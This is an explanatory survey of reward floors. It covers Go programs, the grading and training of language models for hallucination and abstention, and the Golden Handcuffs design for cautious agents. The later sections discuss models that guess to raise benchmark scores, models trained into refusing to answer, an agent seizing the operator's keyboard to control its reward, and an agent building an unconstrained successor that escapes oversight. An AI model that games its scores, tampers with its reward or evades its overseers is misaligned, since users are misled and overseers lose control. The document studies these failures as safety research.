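Pasqualini (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a version of Leela Zero on the small board to predict the margin instead of the winner. It learned to play rationally but made mistakes when the result was close, and it was weaker than SAI. But it had stopped improving too early in training, so the reward may not account for the whole difference in strength.

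A reward that ignores the margin has a drawback in handicap games, where the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. The stronger program's estimated chance of winning may be close to zero for every move, which makes good moves hard to distinguish from bad ones.

### SAI's imaginary bonus points

SAI still counts wins, but it can also ask how likely it would be to win if it had extra points. For each position its network estimates two numbers, the expected final lead a and a measure β of how certain that lead is. The chance of winning with x bonus points is then

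1/(1 + e^(−β(a + x))).

Suppose SAI leads by 20 points and β is 0.5. Its chance of winning is 99.995%. A mistake that loses 5 points reduces this to 99.945%, a difference that is easy to miss in a search. If SAI evaluates the position as though its opponent had 20 extra points, the same mistake reduces its chance from 50% to 8%.

To train the network for a wide range of scores, Morandin and colleagues took positions from the middle of uneven games and restarted play with a komi that made each position even. They then had three strong networks play with an increasing handicap against themselves and against a weaker network that was still better than a strong amateur.

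| Points given to the opponent | Wins against itself | Wins against the weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 97% |
| 2 | 23% | 94% |
| 4 | 15% | 84% |
| 6 | 6% | 64% |
| 8 | 2% | 16% |

SAI also played five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength. It won the first three, giving handicaps of 0, 2 and 4 points, then lost one and won one, giving 6 points in each. It used no imaginary points to choose its moves in these games, so they were still aimed only at winning. It probably did well with handicaps because it had trained with many different komi values.

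When SAI does use imaginary points, it gives them to its opponent if it is ahead and to itself if it is behind, so that the game looks closer than it is. SAI normally won 30% of its games against itself when it played first, which is a slight disadvantage at a komi of 7.5. One strong version of the adjustment cut this to under 1%. SAI won 27% when it applied the same adjustment only while its estimated chance of winning was above 50%. Most of the harm therefore came from using the adjustment when SAI was losing, which kept it from trying long shots that were often worth taking.

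Aiming for points while ahead also made SAI win less often. Playing second, it normally won 69% of games against itself, by an average of 9 points. With the adjustment switched on above a 50% chance of winning, it won about 53%, by an average of 22 points.

Against a weaker opponent, playing patiently sometimes worked better than trying long shots. In one test, the weaker network started with two extra stones on the board, and two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games. When they gave themselves imaginary points, they won 12% and 22.5%. Morandin and colleagues had expected the imaginary points to keep the stronger player steady until its opponent made a mistake. The third network did no better with them, however, and the effect was inconsistent at other handicaps.

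### KataGo's extra reward for points

KataGo adds a small reward for the margin to the reward for winning. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that this was meant to make the program more useful in handicap games and for people analysing their own play. If x is the final margin, KataGo maximises the average of

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and c is the weight on points, which Wu set at 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the current expected margin.

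The arctan curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens on both sides, so each point changes KataGo's utility most when the score is close to the expected result. Suppose the expected result of a handicap game on the full board is a 60-point loss. With c at 0.4, losing by 70 instead lowers the utility by 0.12. If x₀ stayed at zero, the same 10 points would lower it by only 0.01.

Counting only wins and losses changes how readily a losing program gambles. Suppose it can either accept a loss by 10.5 points or try an invasion that wins by 0.5 if it succeeds and loses by 50.5 if it fails.

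| Reward | Chance of success needed to invade |
|---|---|
| Wins only | Above 0% |
| KataGo's, with c = 0.4 | 12% |
| Margin only | 78% |

KataGo's reward still has a floor, at −1.4, but a program now loses some reward if it gives up too many points for a remote chance of winning. Because points can add at most 0.4 to the reward, a small chance of an enormous win also cannot outweigh a likely narrow win, as it can when the program maximises the margin.

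Wu reports no results from handicap matches and doesn't compare KataGo with a version that lacks this reward. KataGo beat ELF, a leading program of the time, in 239 of 400 games. Wu also found that training was about 1.65 times as fast when the network learned to predict the margin and who would own each part of the board. That result is about prediction, and a program can predict the margin accurately while playing only to win.

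### A floor that matches the stakes

When AlphaGo's long shots failed, DeepMind lost nothing more than the game. The $1 million prize went to the winner of the match, whatever the scores, so DeepMind had no more reason than AlphaGo to prefer a narrow defeat to a crushing one. In the first example, invading loses 28 more points on average than defending, but those points have no consequences beyond the game, and invading is four times as likely to win. A principal who wants to win should therefore want the program to invade. The floor limits the principal's own losses too, as it does for someone who buys a lottery ticket with their own money.

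Gambling becomes a fault when the principal cares about losses below the floor. If the players had bet $1,000 on every point, the invasion would cost the program's backer an average of $28,000 more than defending. A student who wants to learn to limit the damage in a lost position also needs a program that distinguishes small losses from large ones. The same question arises for language models graded only right or wrong, because their users may care a great deal about how much harm a wrong answer does.

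## Language models graded only right or wrong

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model therefore scores zero whether it says it doesn't know or invents a wrong answer. Because no answer can score below this floor, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Developers often use the same scores as rewards when they train models with reinforcement learning.

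Each question usually counts separately, so a model starts every question at the floor, as a fund manager does every year. It has no earlier losses to recover and no continuation value to protect. Unlike a Go program's failed long shot, a model's wrong answer can hurt the person who relies on it. Suppose a right answer benefits the user by 1 and a wrong one harms them by 3. A guess with a 30% chance of being right gives the model an average reward of 0.3, while the user loses 1.8 on average. The difference of 2.1 comes from the user's 70% chance of losing 3, which the model's reward leaves out because it can't fall below the floor.

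### How sure a model should be before it answers

A penalty for wrong answers lowers the floor. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, and the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected score from answering is p − c(1 − p), which is above zero when

p > c/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if confidence is above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
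|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A negative score for wrong answers isn't enough by itself. If a right answer scores R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, answering pays when

p > (A − W)/(R − W).

The incentive to guess depends on the gap between the scores for a wrong answer and an abstention, as a share of the gap between the scores for a wrong answer and a right one. Adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change that share.

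| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, a wrong answer and an abstention each lose a point, so the model should still guess. In the fourth row, no score is negative, but giving half a point for abstaining discourages guessing as much as a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer does.

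### Why tests encourage guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading helps to explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they make plausible but false statements. The problem starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones in an even mixture of the two. They prove that

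error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the easier task) − V/E − δ,

where V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For an unknown birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. A model that can't tell them apart makes mistakes on about half of the easier task, so if it is well calibrated it will almost always write the wrong date. For facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.

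A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Later training could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the most influential tests discourage this. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Even a model with a search engine should still guess when the search finds nothing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a ten-point scale and might still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing some false statements.

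OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the scoring rule above to those results.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
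| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

Compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, o4-mini got 2 more questions right per hundred and 49 more wrong. It ranks higher on accuracy, but a penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show why one guessed more. OpenAI accepts that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. It argues that developers want to do well on public rankings and therefore build models that guess.

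### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each test question. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. They suggest thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (Their paper lists the middle penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams already work this way.

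Researchers had penalized wrong answers before, but usually without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues think that this leaves developers arguing over the right penalty, because the harm from a mistake depends on who is asking and why. No single level of caution is best under every penalty, but a model that is told the penalty in the question can adjust how readily it answers and so do best under all of them. Testers can check whether a model does this by comparing its accuracy and error rates under different stated penalties.

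Kalai and colleagues also want to change the best-known tests rather than add specialised ones, because a model that loses points on hundreds of ordinary tests gains little from doing well on one test of honesty. One of their examples is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software work. Guessing may be more acceptable there. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that failed attempts can be useful in tasks such as programming. If an automatic check catches a bad program before anyone uses it, the failure does the user little harm, so the floor roughly matches the user's own losses.

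The proposal still treats all mistakes alike. A model that is 80% sure of a drug dose and 80% sure of a film's release date gets the same expected score from answering either question. A penalty of 3 moves the floor from 0 to −3, but a more harmful mistake still doesn't lower the score any further. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that a three-way choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" is at least better than a two-way one. Long answers are harder to score because they can contain several mistakes or express partial doubt.

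### What different rewards teach

Training experiments provide more direct evidence because researchers can change only the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with either a two-value or a three-value reward. The two-value reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-value reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

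The learning algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-value reward gives both −1 and the model learns nothing. The three-value reward favours the abstention. When a group also contains a right answer, the two-value reward pushes the model away from abstaining.

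The results below are averages over four tests of factual knowledge, taken without access to reference documents.

| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama | Two values | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Llama | Three values | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen | None | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen | Two values | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% |
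| Qwen | Three values | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |

The two-value reward produced more right answers but also more wrong ones, because the models almost stopped abstaining. With the three-value reward, Llama gave less than half as many wrong answers as before training and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. Qwen lost four points. But on one of the tests, when Llama could consult documents, training with the three-value reward raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%.

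Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same two models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Both models then abstained on 0.0% of questions in all four knowledge tests. Wei and colleagues had used −1 instead of 0, with nearly the same outcome, as the formula predicts. But in Gao and colleagues' tests, right-or-wrong training improved accuracy so much that Llama also gave fewer wrong answers.

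A reward with only two values can also encourage abstention if "I don't know" gets the higher one. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a reward of 0 if any part of a response contradicted documents from the web, and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of general knowledge, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA.

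Under this reward, the safest policy is to abstain every time. Chen and colleagues prevented that partly with a KL penalty, a common addition that lowers the reward as a model drifts from its original behaviour. Suppose a model is asked the same question many times and is right 60% of the time, wrong 30% and abstains 10%. The smallest change that removes the wrong answers leaves it right six times out of seven. If it had been right 2% of the time, wrong 90% and abstained 8%, the smallest such change would make it abstain four times out of five. A model that stays close to its original behaviour therefore tends to answer when it knows the answer and abstain otherwise.

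The experiment roughly followed this pattern. The share of right answers fell by less than 15% in relative terms, and the model mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. When Chen and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten anything. But when the KL penalty was too weak, a model learned to write short, uninformative responses with few claims to contradict. The researchers also stopped training if performance on any of ten other tests dropped by more than 10%, which may have helped prevent too much abstention.

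### When a penalty silences the model

The three-value reward can also make a model abstain too much. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, which updated the model after every 64 examples, Llama soon abstained on every question. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining kept earning an above-average reward. Once the model always abstained, every response earned the same reward and it stopped learning. With larger batches, it became less accurate early on but did not collapse as completely.

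Gao and colleagues' own method, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. An abstention earns −1 if at least one response in the group is right and +1 if none is. A wrong answer earns −1 either way. In the first stage of training, half the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, which encourages the model to find answers it knows. When all the questions used those rewards in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it produced no abstentions for the second stage to reward.

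These are the results for Llama on NaturalQuestions, a test based on real search queries, with scores for two penalties added.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right or wrong | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Three values | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
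| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL works best with a penalty of 1, while the three-value reward works best with a penalty of 3. This may be because KARL partly restores the floor. In a group with one right answer, KARL treats abstentions as harshly as mistakes, so a model that gets a question right only occasionally learns to keep guessing.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) explains why a penalty that would work for a perfectly rational agent can make a model that learns by small adjustments stop answering. In one of the paper's simulations, a model gets some questions right 90% of the time and others 20% of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, so the model should answer only when it is more than 82% confident. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, while answering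 a hard one loses 3.4. If the model's tendency to answer is partly shared between questions, the losses on hard questions teach it to stop answering easy ones too.

The model then has trouble recovering. Suppose it answers with probability s. The effect of the reward and the pull of the KL penalty towards the original behaviour are both proportional to s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 at s = 50% but only about 0.001 at s = 0.1%, so both effects are about 250 times weaker. The KL penalty therefore does little to restore the original behaviour once the model has almost stopped answering. A developer might not notice the problem, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering.

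Che and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points, and had it use its first word to choose whether to answer or refuse. They then tested it on 500 other questions that it could usually answer correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 100%. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, and began again only after more than 6,000.

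The collapse happens only when answering every question would lose points on average. In the simulation, with a penalty of 1, answering everything would earn an average of 0.1 points per question, and the model did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues' models may have kept answering because their training data was easy enough to avoid such a loss. But average losses may be common on hard questions. When Artificial Analysis introduced a difficult knowledge test in November 2025, all but three of the models it tried were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Che and colleagues tested only one family of models and did not test models that refuse in their own words.

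Like reward clipping, GRPO can cancel the effect of a large penalty, because it divides each response's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If 15 of 16 responses are abstentions and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets an adjusted score of −3.9 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once the model rarely answers, any penalty acts as if it were 1, and the model learns to answer whenever its confidence exceeds 50%, even if the designer wanted a 90% threshold.

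### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports how confident it is, and a separate rule later withholds any answer whose reported confidence is too low. If the model reports confidence r and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − r)².

The squared term comes from the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A model that is right with probability p gets the highest expected reward by reporting r = p. Reporting 90% when the true probability is 30% lowers the expected reward by 0.36.

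The first term is necessary because a model can report its confidence accurately by always answering wrong and stating zero confidence. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is αp + 1 − p(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | Reward for confidence only (α = 0) | Reward for both (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 2.71 |

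Without a reward for right answers, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 removes this incentive. They note that Damani, Puri and colleagues had already trained models on a combination of correctness and a Brier score in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Che and colleagues add the explanation that this combination avoids the collapse because the model never stops answering, so it keeps learning from every question.

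Che and colleagues used this reward on the mixture of questions that the small Qwen model had stopped answering. This time, the share of answers confident enough to pass the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of answers passing and 94% accuracy. But the researchers used a small trained component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, and did not test whether the model could report it reliably in words.

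This approach also lets different users apply different penalties to the same model. An answer with 80% confidence is worth showing to someone for whom a mistake does 3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not to someone for whom it does 9 times as much. But training must not reintroduce the flat part of the payoff. When Che and colleagues made the confidence score constant below the threshold in a simulation, the model's reported confidence drifted up or down to the threshold and became less useful.

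### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, which launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score effectively uses a penalty of 1, since it rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals at zero. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including refusals. This rate shows how often a model guesses when it cannot give the right answer.

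The table combines figures that Artificial Analysis published in autumn 2026. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra from its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the other three from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
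|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The rate has fallen most for Google's models, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon about a year later. OpenAI cut its rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and according to Artificial Analysis this did not reduce accuracy.

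A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In Artificial Analysis's list from around September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A high rate matters less for a model that knows more. A model that gets 67% of questions right and guesses on half the rest is wrong on about one question in six, the same as a model that gets 20% right and guesses on a fifth of the rest.

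Public rankings have also begun to penalise guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its overall index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. Under these weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right and guesses wrong on half the rest, answering one more question raises its index score only if it is more than about 77% sure of the answer. But the index also includes 1,000 difficult exam questions on which only right answers count.

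The hallucination rates do not show how each developer rewarded its model. A model might guess because it was trained with right-or-wrong rewards or because it is overconfident. A low rate could come from a penalty for mistakes, training for accurate confidence, or something else. Asking the same questions with different stated penalties, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would narrow down the explanations. If a model guesses freely when mistakes carry no penalty but abstains when each mistake loses 9 points, it can detect its own uncertainty, and its guesses are a response to the reward floor. If it guesses just as often under both rules, it may be overconfident, or training may have made it guess regardless of the instructions.

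## A proposal to make an agent expect it has much to lose

Penalties for crashes and wrong answers lower a reward floor, but a designer must decide in advance which outcomes to penalise, which is difficult when an agent may find plans nobody has thought of. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a design called Golden Handcuffs, which lowers the floor only in the agent's beliefs. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could fall as low as −L, where the designer chooses L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from an unfamiliar plan.

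Golden handcuffs are benefits that an employee would lose by leaving. Franchise value can restrain a bank in much the same way, since a bank loses its future profits if it fails. The proposal differs in that the agent never has to actually lose L.

### A small gain against a large imagined loss

Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.9 if it carries on as usual. A new plan promises 1, but the agent thinks there is a probability q that the plan is a trap, after which every reward will be −L. The plan is then worth

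(1 − q) − qL = 1 − q(1 + L),

which is less than 0.9 when q is above 0.1/(1 + L).

| L | Refuses if the chance of a trap is above | Value of the plan with a 1% chance of a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 9 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 999 | 0.01% | −9.00 |

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the kind of plan such an agent should refuse. An operator judges an agent's work and types its reward into a computer. The agent cannot tell whether its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or only on what someone types. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out. With L at 99, a Golden Handcuffs agent that already earned 0.9 would leave the keyboard alone if it thought the chance of a trap was above 0.1%.

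### Why the agent fears new plans in particular

Golden Handcuffs builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and adjusts the weights as it learns.

Some of these programs predict a reward of −L for ordinary behaviour, and experience soon lowers their weight. If a program predicts a 10% chance of −L on every step, 100 steps without that reward cut its weight by a factor of about 38,000 relative to a program that predicted no chance of it. Other programs copy the true environment until some event first happens, and then give −L forever. Until that event, they predict as well as the true environment, so experience cannot lower their weight relative to it.

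Such a program keeps more weight the simpler the event is, because each extra bit of length halves the weight. If describing the event takes nine extra bits, the trap has 1/512 (about 0.2%) of the weight of the program it copies. That is enough to make the agent in the example refuse when L is 99.

Leike and Hutter (2015) had already shown in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this fear can keep an agent following a poor policy. They gave AIXI a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting beliefs under which departing from a chosen policy probably leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy, however poor, as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from it. If that amount is 0.01, the agent believes that departing has about a 99% chance of leading to zero reward forever, so it expects less than 0.01 from doing so.

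Leike and Hutter meant this as a warning that AIXI can behave badly if its starting beliefs are badly chosen. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration can ease the problem. But exploration can be dangerous, so Golden Handcuffs leaves it to mentors, which are policies the designer trusts, such as human operators.

### When a mentor takes over

On each step, the agent follows this procedure:

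1. If a mentor period is under way, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, a new mentor period may begin at random. The agent then picks a mentor at random and lets it act for a set number of steps.
3. If no period begins, the agent calculates the highest value it could expect from its current position. If this is −1 or less, a mentor acts.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

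Value here means expected discounted reward, scaled so that a constant reward of 0.9 has a value of 0.9. Real rewards are never negative, so poor results alone cannot trigger the hand-over in step 3. The agent must also believe that it may be in a trap or unable to avoid one. A 2/(1 + L) chance of receiving −L forever lowers the value of its future to −1, even if that future would otherwise be perfect. When L is 99, this chance is 2%.

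The random mentor periods become longer but less frequent. In the version that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, a period begins at step t with probability 1/t^(1/3) and lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

| Step | Chance that a period begins | Length in steps | Share of time under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
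| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

At one action per second, the agent would reach its billionth step after 32 years. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to prove a result about the long run, and a practical version would need a much lighter schedule.

### How well the agent performs

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. They define the agent's shortfall at each step as how much less reward it can expect than the best mentor could by taking over from the same position. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T, so the average squared shortfall approaches zero. The number of steps with a shortfall above any fixed size also grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T.

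The proof assumes that the true environment is one of those the agent considers and that real rewards never fall below zero. The comparison always starts from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

The guarantee also takes effect very slowly when L is large. One term in the limit on the total is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), but the total can never exceed T, because no shortfall is larger than 1. With L at 99, the limit is therefore uninformative for roughly the first 200 trillion steps. The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

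### What the agent will not be the first to do

The safety result covers any event that a program can recognise from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event on its own initiative until a mentor has caused it. If the mentors never cause some catastrophe, the agent won't either. The designer doesn't have to describe the catastrophe, only to choose an L large enough for the length of its description.

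But each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L the designer needs. Even if C were zero, an event with a 10-bit description would require an L of about 1,000. A 100-bit description, about as long as 12 letters of ordinary text, would require an L of about 10^30. The performance guarantee would still hold, but it would have no practical value.

A more common way to keep an agent close to trusted behaviour is a KL penalty, like those used in training language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail in new situations. The penalty might keep the agent close to a program that imitates trusted people. In a situation it has never seen, a good imitator cannot predict with certainty what those people would do, so it gives some probability to simple behaviour that they would never choose. If the imitator gives a harmful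 policy a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent can follow that policy for any length of time with a total KL divergence of about 7.

More data helps surprisingly little, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain.

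### An agent that is already doing badly

An agent with poor prospects has less to lose, so it should be more willing to gamble. If carrying on is worth v, the agent accepts a plan that promises 1 as long as the chance of a trap is below

(1 − v)/(1 + L).

The table compares an agent that believes the floor is 0 with one that believes it is −99, ignoring the hand-over to a mentor.

| Value of carrying on | Highest risk accepted, floor of 0 | Highest risk accepted, floor of −99 |
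|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| −1 | – | 2% |
| −50 | – | 51% |
| −99 | – | 100% |

An agent that earns nothing and believes it cannot do worse will try anything. The dogmatic prior doesn't prevent this, because its trap pays zero, which is no worse than what the agent already earns. Leike and Hutter write that an agent that expects very little from its policy "does not have much to lose". Under Golden Handcuffs, an agent that earns nothing still believes it could lose 99, so it accepts no more than a 1% risk of that loss.

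Even with the lower floor, an agent that believed it was already close to −99 would still gamble for resurrection. The hand-over largely prevents this, because a mentor takes control once the agent's value falls to −1. While the agent is in charge, it never accepts a risk of 2% or more. It also plans as though it will always stay in control, so it doesn't take extra risks in the hope of rescue by a mentor, as a bank might if it expected a bailout.

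However, the hand-over does not apply to an agent whose results are merely poor. An agent that expects a reward of zero stays in control and accepts ten times as much risk as one that expects 0.9. Handing over also does not guarantee a good outcome, because the mentor may take over when no safe option is left. A human mentor whose job depends on a recovery could even have a reason to gamble.

### Familiar gambles and harmless novelties

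Golden Handcuffs doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a reward floor that it knows from experience. Suppose its usual work earns 0.4, while a familiar bet earns 1 or 0 with equal chances. If the bet fails, the owner loses far more than the agent's reward shows. Once the agent has seen mentors lose the bet many times and receive 0 each time, it has little reason to fear −L. It values the bet at about 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so it takes the bet. To prevent this, the designer would have to change the actual rewards or keep the mentors from ever demonstrating the bet.

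The agent also avoids harmless new things. If L is large enough, it will hand over control at step one million even if nothing unusual has happened, because "step one million" is a short description of something new. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and that it may be unable to achieve a superhuman result if none of the mentors can.

The agent can still improve on its mentors by making better use of familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter prove this in a simple case for an earlier design, which plans for the worst of the environments it considers most likely. In that case, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions that earn rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. They also argue informally that people often overlook patterns that a cautious agent could safely exploit.

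It is less clear whether an agent can be both very safe and very useful. Cohen said on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020) that he did not know how useful the earlier design would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a method with no knowledge of human values might not be able to both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. This objection also applies to Golden Handcuffs, because L controls both how safe the agent is and how often it refuses to act.

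### From an ideal agent to a real one

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because it would have to consider every possible program. Cohen and Hutter show how to limit the agent to environments that a program can simulate within a set time, but the calculations are still far too slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate the agent. They say experiments are needed to learn whether anyone can find a useful balance between performance and safety.

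Real agents would also have to recognise when to hand over. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), language-model agents completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed. When some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it, they completed only 4–24%. Noticing missing information and noticing a new kind of danger both require an agent to recognise what it doesn't know, though they are different abilities. Training with a reward for asking good questions improved one model's judgment, including on types of task it had not trained on.

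The guarantees also depend on the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program's behaviour, might make it safe to use more adventurous mentors. But a mentor that is safe when it starts a task may not be safe when it takes over halfway through, because it has to continue from whatever situation the agent and other mentors have created.

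Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the new one.
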